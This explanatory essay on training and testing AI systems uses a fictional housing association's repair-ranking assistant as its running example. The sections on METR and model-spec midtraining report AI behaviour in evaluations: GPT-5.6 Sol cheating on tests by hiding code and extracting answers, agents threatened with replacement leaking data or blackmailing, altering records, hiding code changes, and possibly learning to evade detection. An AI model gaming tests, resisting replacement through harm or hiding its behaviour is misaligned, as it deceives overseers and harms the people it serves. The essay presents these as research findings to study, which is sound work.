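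In practice, a second program searches for cases with high regret and adds them to training. The researchers tried this in three simulated mazes. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the intended one, about 10% of levels in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods already worked at 1%.

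The methods need an estimate of the best possible reward, and in the most complex maze a poor estimate made one of them do worse than ordinary training. If no training level separates the goals, the search can't find one unless it can create such levels itself. The methods also assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual cases, so somebody still has to know the right answer in those cases.

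The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% come from games, and they differ too much to give a general rule of thumb. The invented association can't use them to work out how many variations of the lift and fuse-box requests its training data needs, so the developer has to test the trained system.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking develops as training continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

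They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

To describe the curve, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $K$, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for 1,000 answers. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gain in the gold score was

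$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now stand for constants that depend on the proxy. By the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has disappeared at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

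Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers that score two points higher then raises true quality by only one point on average. The noise shrinks the gain but never makes average quality fall. Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong about unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons the proxy was trained on, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

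More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Reward models built on current language models probably need fewer. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked no better than stopping early. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If the developer retrains the reward model so that the total distance $d$ is covered in $k$ equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

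$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. If the quality of answers varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the answers in the data is relevant to any one request, then $M$ comparisons allow a true gain of at most

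$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's limit on the gain by only 38%, even if every answer is relevant. The formula also suggests when to stop, because moving the policy further than about $\log(pM)$ cannot bring more true improvement and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

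Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality and finds that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too.

All these experiments define true quality as a model's output, so they cover only the gap between the reward model and the judgements it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out that the same problem also arises from the gap between people's judgements and their actual intent, which the experimental set-up can't capture.

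The invented association's developer therefore can't use the rubric's score to decide when to stop training. Instead, the developer can save a copy of the assistant at regular intervals and have Ruth and Colin grade 20 replies from each copy, without telling them which copy produced which replies. The best copy is the last one before their grades level off or fall, even if the rubric's score is still rising.

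### Cheating on tests

Current models also exploit scores when developers and outside evaluators test them. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

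| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Different ways of counting cheating change the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the figures robust and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The finding concerns behaviour in tests, so it doesn't identify which training rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat. But it shows how misleading a pass rate can be if nobody reads how the system passed. The invented association should decide what counts as a pass before it tests anything. Otherwise, it may count a request as a success when the assistant has closed it without a repair.

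### Whether reasons carry further than examples

Developers increasingly train language models on a *model specification*, sometimes called a constitution, which describes how the model should behave and often why. In spring 2026, several experiments tested whether this makes good behaviour extend to more new situations than training on demonstrations alone does.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between a model's general training and its training on demonstrations, in which the model trains on artificial documents that discuss the specification. They first tried it with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy of a small model trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed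 them to a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. The documents determined how each copy generalised from those conversations. The first preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

They then ran a more serious test, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. The demonstrations contained only ordinary conversations, so the situation was new to the model. The table gives the share of cases in which each of two models did something harmful.

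| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this result. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents, so part of the advantage is that the documents reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

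The same researchers compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions improved behaviour in new situations, but reasons did more than sub-rules to stop models from twisting a rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B misused rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

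Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar results from Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up an opportunity to do harm. The examples closely resembled the test, yet the rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well although it looked nothing like the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

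It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the reasons themselves. The examples with explanations were also better written, and rewriting the advice to fit the constitution was the most important step in preparing it. The two studies also share three authors and use closely related tests.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. A model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, then on mathematics and coding. The documents affected its answers to questions that closely resembled them. In realistic conversations, it did about as well as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and in tasks where it acted as an agent, the documents made no consistent difference.

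This contradicts the other results less directly than it may appear to. OpenAI's documents told fictional stories and did not explain a specification, and the later training contained no demonstrations of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that documents need accompanying demonstrations. The evidence so far favours using both, but it comes mostly from artificial dilemmas in which an AI might betray its employer. Nobody has shown that the method works for an ordinary task such as ranking repairs. Still, the invented association could try it with little effort, because the spring interviews recovered some of the reasons behind the winter rankings. The developer can train the assistant on "first, because a newborn can't keep warm" instead of just "first".

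### Testing the principles themselves

Written principles can guide a system only as far as they are consistent and complete. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, discussed earlier, also tests whether disagreement between models points to faults in a specification. In one of its scenarios, an employee with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

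Three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed to comply in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. When several different answers all break the rules, this suggests that no answer could have satisfied them, and the researchers found principles that contradict each other in such cases. In other cases, very different answers all complied because the specification gave no guidance on which was better.

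The judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and a three-judge version of kappa was 0.42. Some disagreements usefully revealed different readings of the same words, but they also make the failure rates approximate. The rates don't apply to everyday use because the scenarios are designed to be difficult.

The invented association can check its own short list of rules for the same problems. One rule forbids the assistant to tell a tenant to repair an electrical fault. Another requires every reply about a danger to explain how to stay safe until help comes. If a tenant writes that a socket is sparking, the obvious safety advice is to switch off the power at the main switch, but a cautious grader might count that as a repair. Colin, who is qualified to decide what is dangerous, rewrites the first rule to allow this advice, provided that the main switch shows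 no sign of heat or damage.

### How to build the test

The experiments suggest a procedure that a small team can follow:

1. *Hold back cases.* Before training, staff and tenants write requests and agree on the right answers. The developer keeps these out of the training data and doesn't use them to adjust the system. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in a test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but not on separate checks.
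2. *Separate what always went together.* The team lists features that nearly always occurred together in the demonstrations and writes cases that have one without the other.
3. *Change one feature at a time.* Each case gets a twin that differs in a single detail, along with a note on whether the answer should change.
4. *Return to the stakeholders.* If they can't agree on the right answer to a case, the team doesn't count it as a pass or a failure. It takes the case back to whoever has the authority to decide.

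Langosco and colleagues give an example of step 2. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour more than the shape. The example also illustrates step 4. The training reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered, so only the person who wanted the line could say whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

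In the invented winter records, the two features to separate are heating and danger. The lift and the fuse box are now in the training data, so the test needs new cases:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | The boiler flame has turned yellow and the tenant has headaches | A radiator knocks at night |
| Not heating | A balcony rail on the third floor is loose | A cupboard hinge is broken |

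"Heating first" and "danger to health first" both rank the boiler highest and the hinge lowest. They rank the radiator and the balcony rail differently, so those are the cases to study.

Cases like these can reveal a fault, but they can't show how common it is, because somebody picked them for being revealing. To estimate a rate, the team needs a random sample of ordinary cases. The formula for the chance of seeing no mistakes in a mock-up, $(1-p)^n$, also works in reverse. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate $p$ that a clean result on $n$ independent cases leaves reasonably open:

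$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 cases, $p$ is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence a system that passes all 60 could still have a failure rate of about one in 20. With one failure among the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 cases without a failure.

The cases also have to be independent. If 60 cases are 20 requests in three slightly different versions each, the team may learn little more from them than from 20 cases, and the limit for 20 is 14%. This is another reason to keep the twins from step 3 apart from the random sample.

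### Sixty summer requests

In July, the invented association lets the assistant rank incoming requests without showing anyone its lists, while staff carry on as before. At the end of the month, the developer draws 60 requests at random, taking no more than one from each household and excluding any requests that arose from the same storm or power cut. Staff sort the 60 into "today", "this week" and "later" without seeing the assistant's answers. The assistant had sorted all 60 the same way.

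The assistant's failure rate for July requests is probably below 5%, but only six of the 60 sampled requests were dangerous. Although it handled all six correctly, its failure rate on dangerous requests could still be as high as 39%. The sample mostly shows that the assistant can recognise routine problems, such as a dripping tap. The result also covers only requests like those that arrived that July, so it provides little evidence of how the assistant would handle a flood, a heatwave or tenants who phone instead of writing.

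The cases that staff and tenants held back in spring are more revealing:

| Request | Changed detail | What should happen | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose balcony rail on the third floor | The balcony is at ground level | Moves down | Moves down |
| Dripping tap, first message | It is the tenant's third message | Stays where it is | Stays where it is |
| Burning smell from a socket | The tenant calls it "a fishy smell" | Stays in "today" | Drops to "later" |
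| Wasps' nest outside a bedroom window | The tenant is severely allergic to stings | No agreed answer | Moves up |

Colin wrote the case about the socket because overheating electrical fittings can smell of fish. The assistant mistook the smell for a drain problem and sent a friendly reply about the drains. When the developer scores the reply with the rubric, it gets nearly full marks, because the grader model doesn't recognise the hazard either. The fault is therefore in the objective, not in a goal learned too narrowly, such as "put the word *burning* first", and more training would have reinforced the mistake. Colin writes a list of warning signs for the grader, and the developer retrains the assistant and tests it with descriptions that aren't on the list, such as "hot plastic".

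The wasp case goes back to the stakeholders. Staff have always treated nests as a matter for the council, while tenants on the panel think a nest is an emergency if someone has an allergy. The manager decides that the association will pay for same-day removal if anyone in the home has a severe allergy, and records this in the log. The developer can now add the case to the training data. Someone then has to write a new test case, because one the system has trained on no longer tests how it handles new situations.

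### Problems that nobody can see

This way of working relies on finding a problem, fixing it and testing again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that it fails when the people doing it can't see the problem. He is concerned with AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but says the basic mechanism applies to weak systems too.

Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback works the same way. People systematically overlook some mistakes, so training that rewards whatever looks good will remove the mistakes they notice and select for the ones they miss, even if nobody intends it.

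Sometimes people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. His real example is leaded petrol, whose harm took decades to appear and would not have shown up in any laboratory test of an engine. He also uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that trial and error can teach a system to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not to help them work out whether they should.

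Wentworth himself raises the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that humanity survived the resulting disasters only because people lacked the means to cause worse ones. He also quotes the researcher Richard Ngo's complaint that Wentworth doesn't understand how valuable gradual experiment is to those who believe in it, but this complaint doesn't address the mechanism.

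Later experiments show that a measure kept out of training can reveal some hidden problems. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score revealed a decline that the proxy score alone would have concealed. Because they had separate checks, Kutasov and colleagues noticed that training on test-like cases had fixed only the symptom. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested a wider range of simulated workplaces and found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. Testing in new situations can therefore uncover problems when an old test no longer reveals any.

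METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It gives some of the credit to OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which would have pushed the model to conceal its intentions. But METR also says, much as Wentworth does, that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned to do this by testing it before release, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

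None of these replies helps when every available measure misses the same problem. If tenants and staff overlook a hazard and the rubric omits it, a held-back test written by the same people will omit it too, and fresh feedback from them won't reveal it.

The invented association's nearest thing to an independent measure is a monthly inspection. An inspector who hasn't seen the assistant's rankings checks ten homes chosen at random, including some whose tenants have never sent a request. In September she finds black mould behind a wardrobe in a flat whose tenant had written once, in May, about a musty smell. The assistant had answered politely, the tenant had thanked it, and both Ruth and Colin had graded the reply as fit to send.
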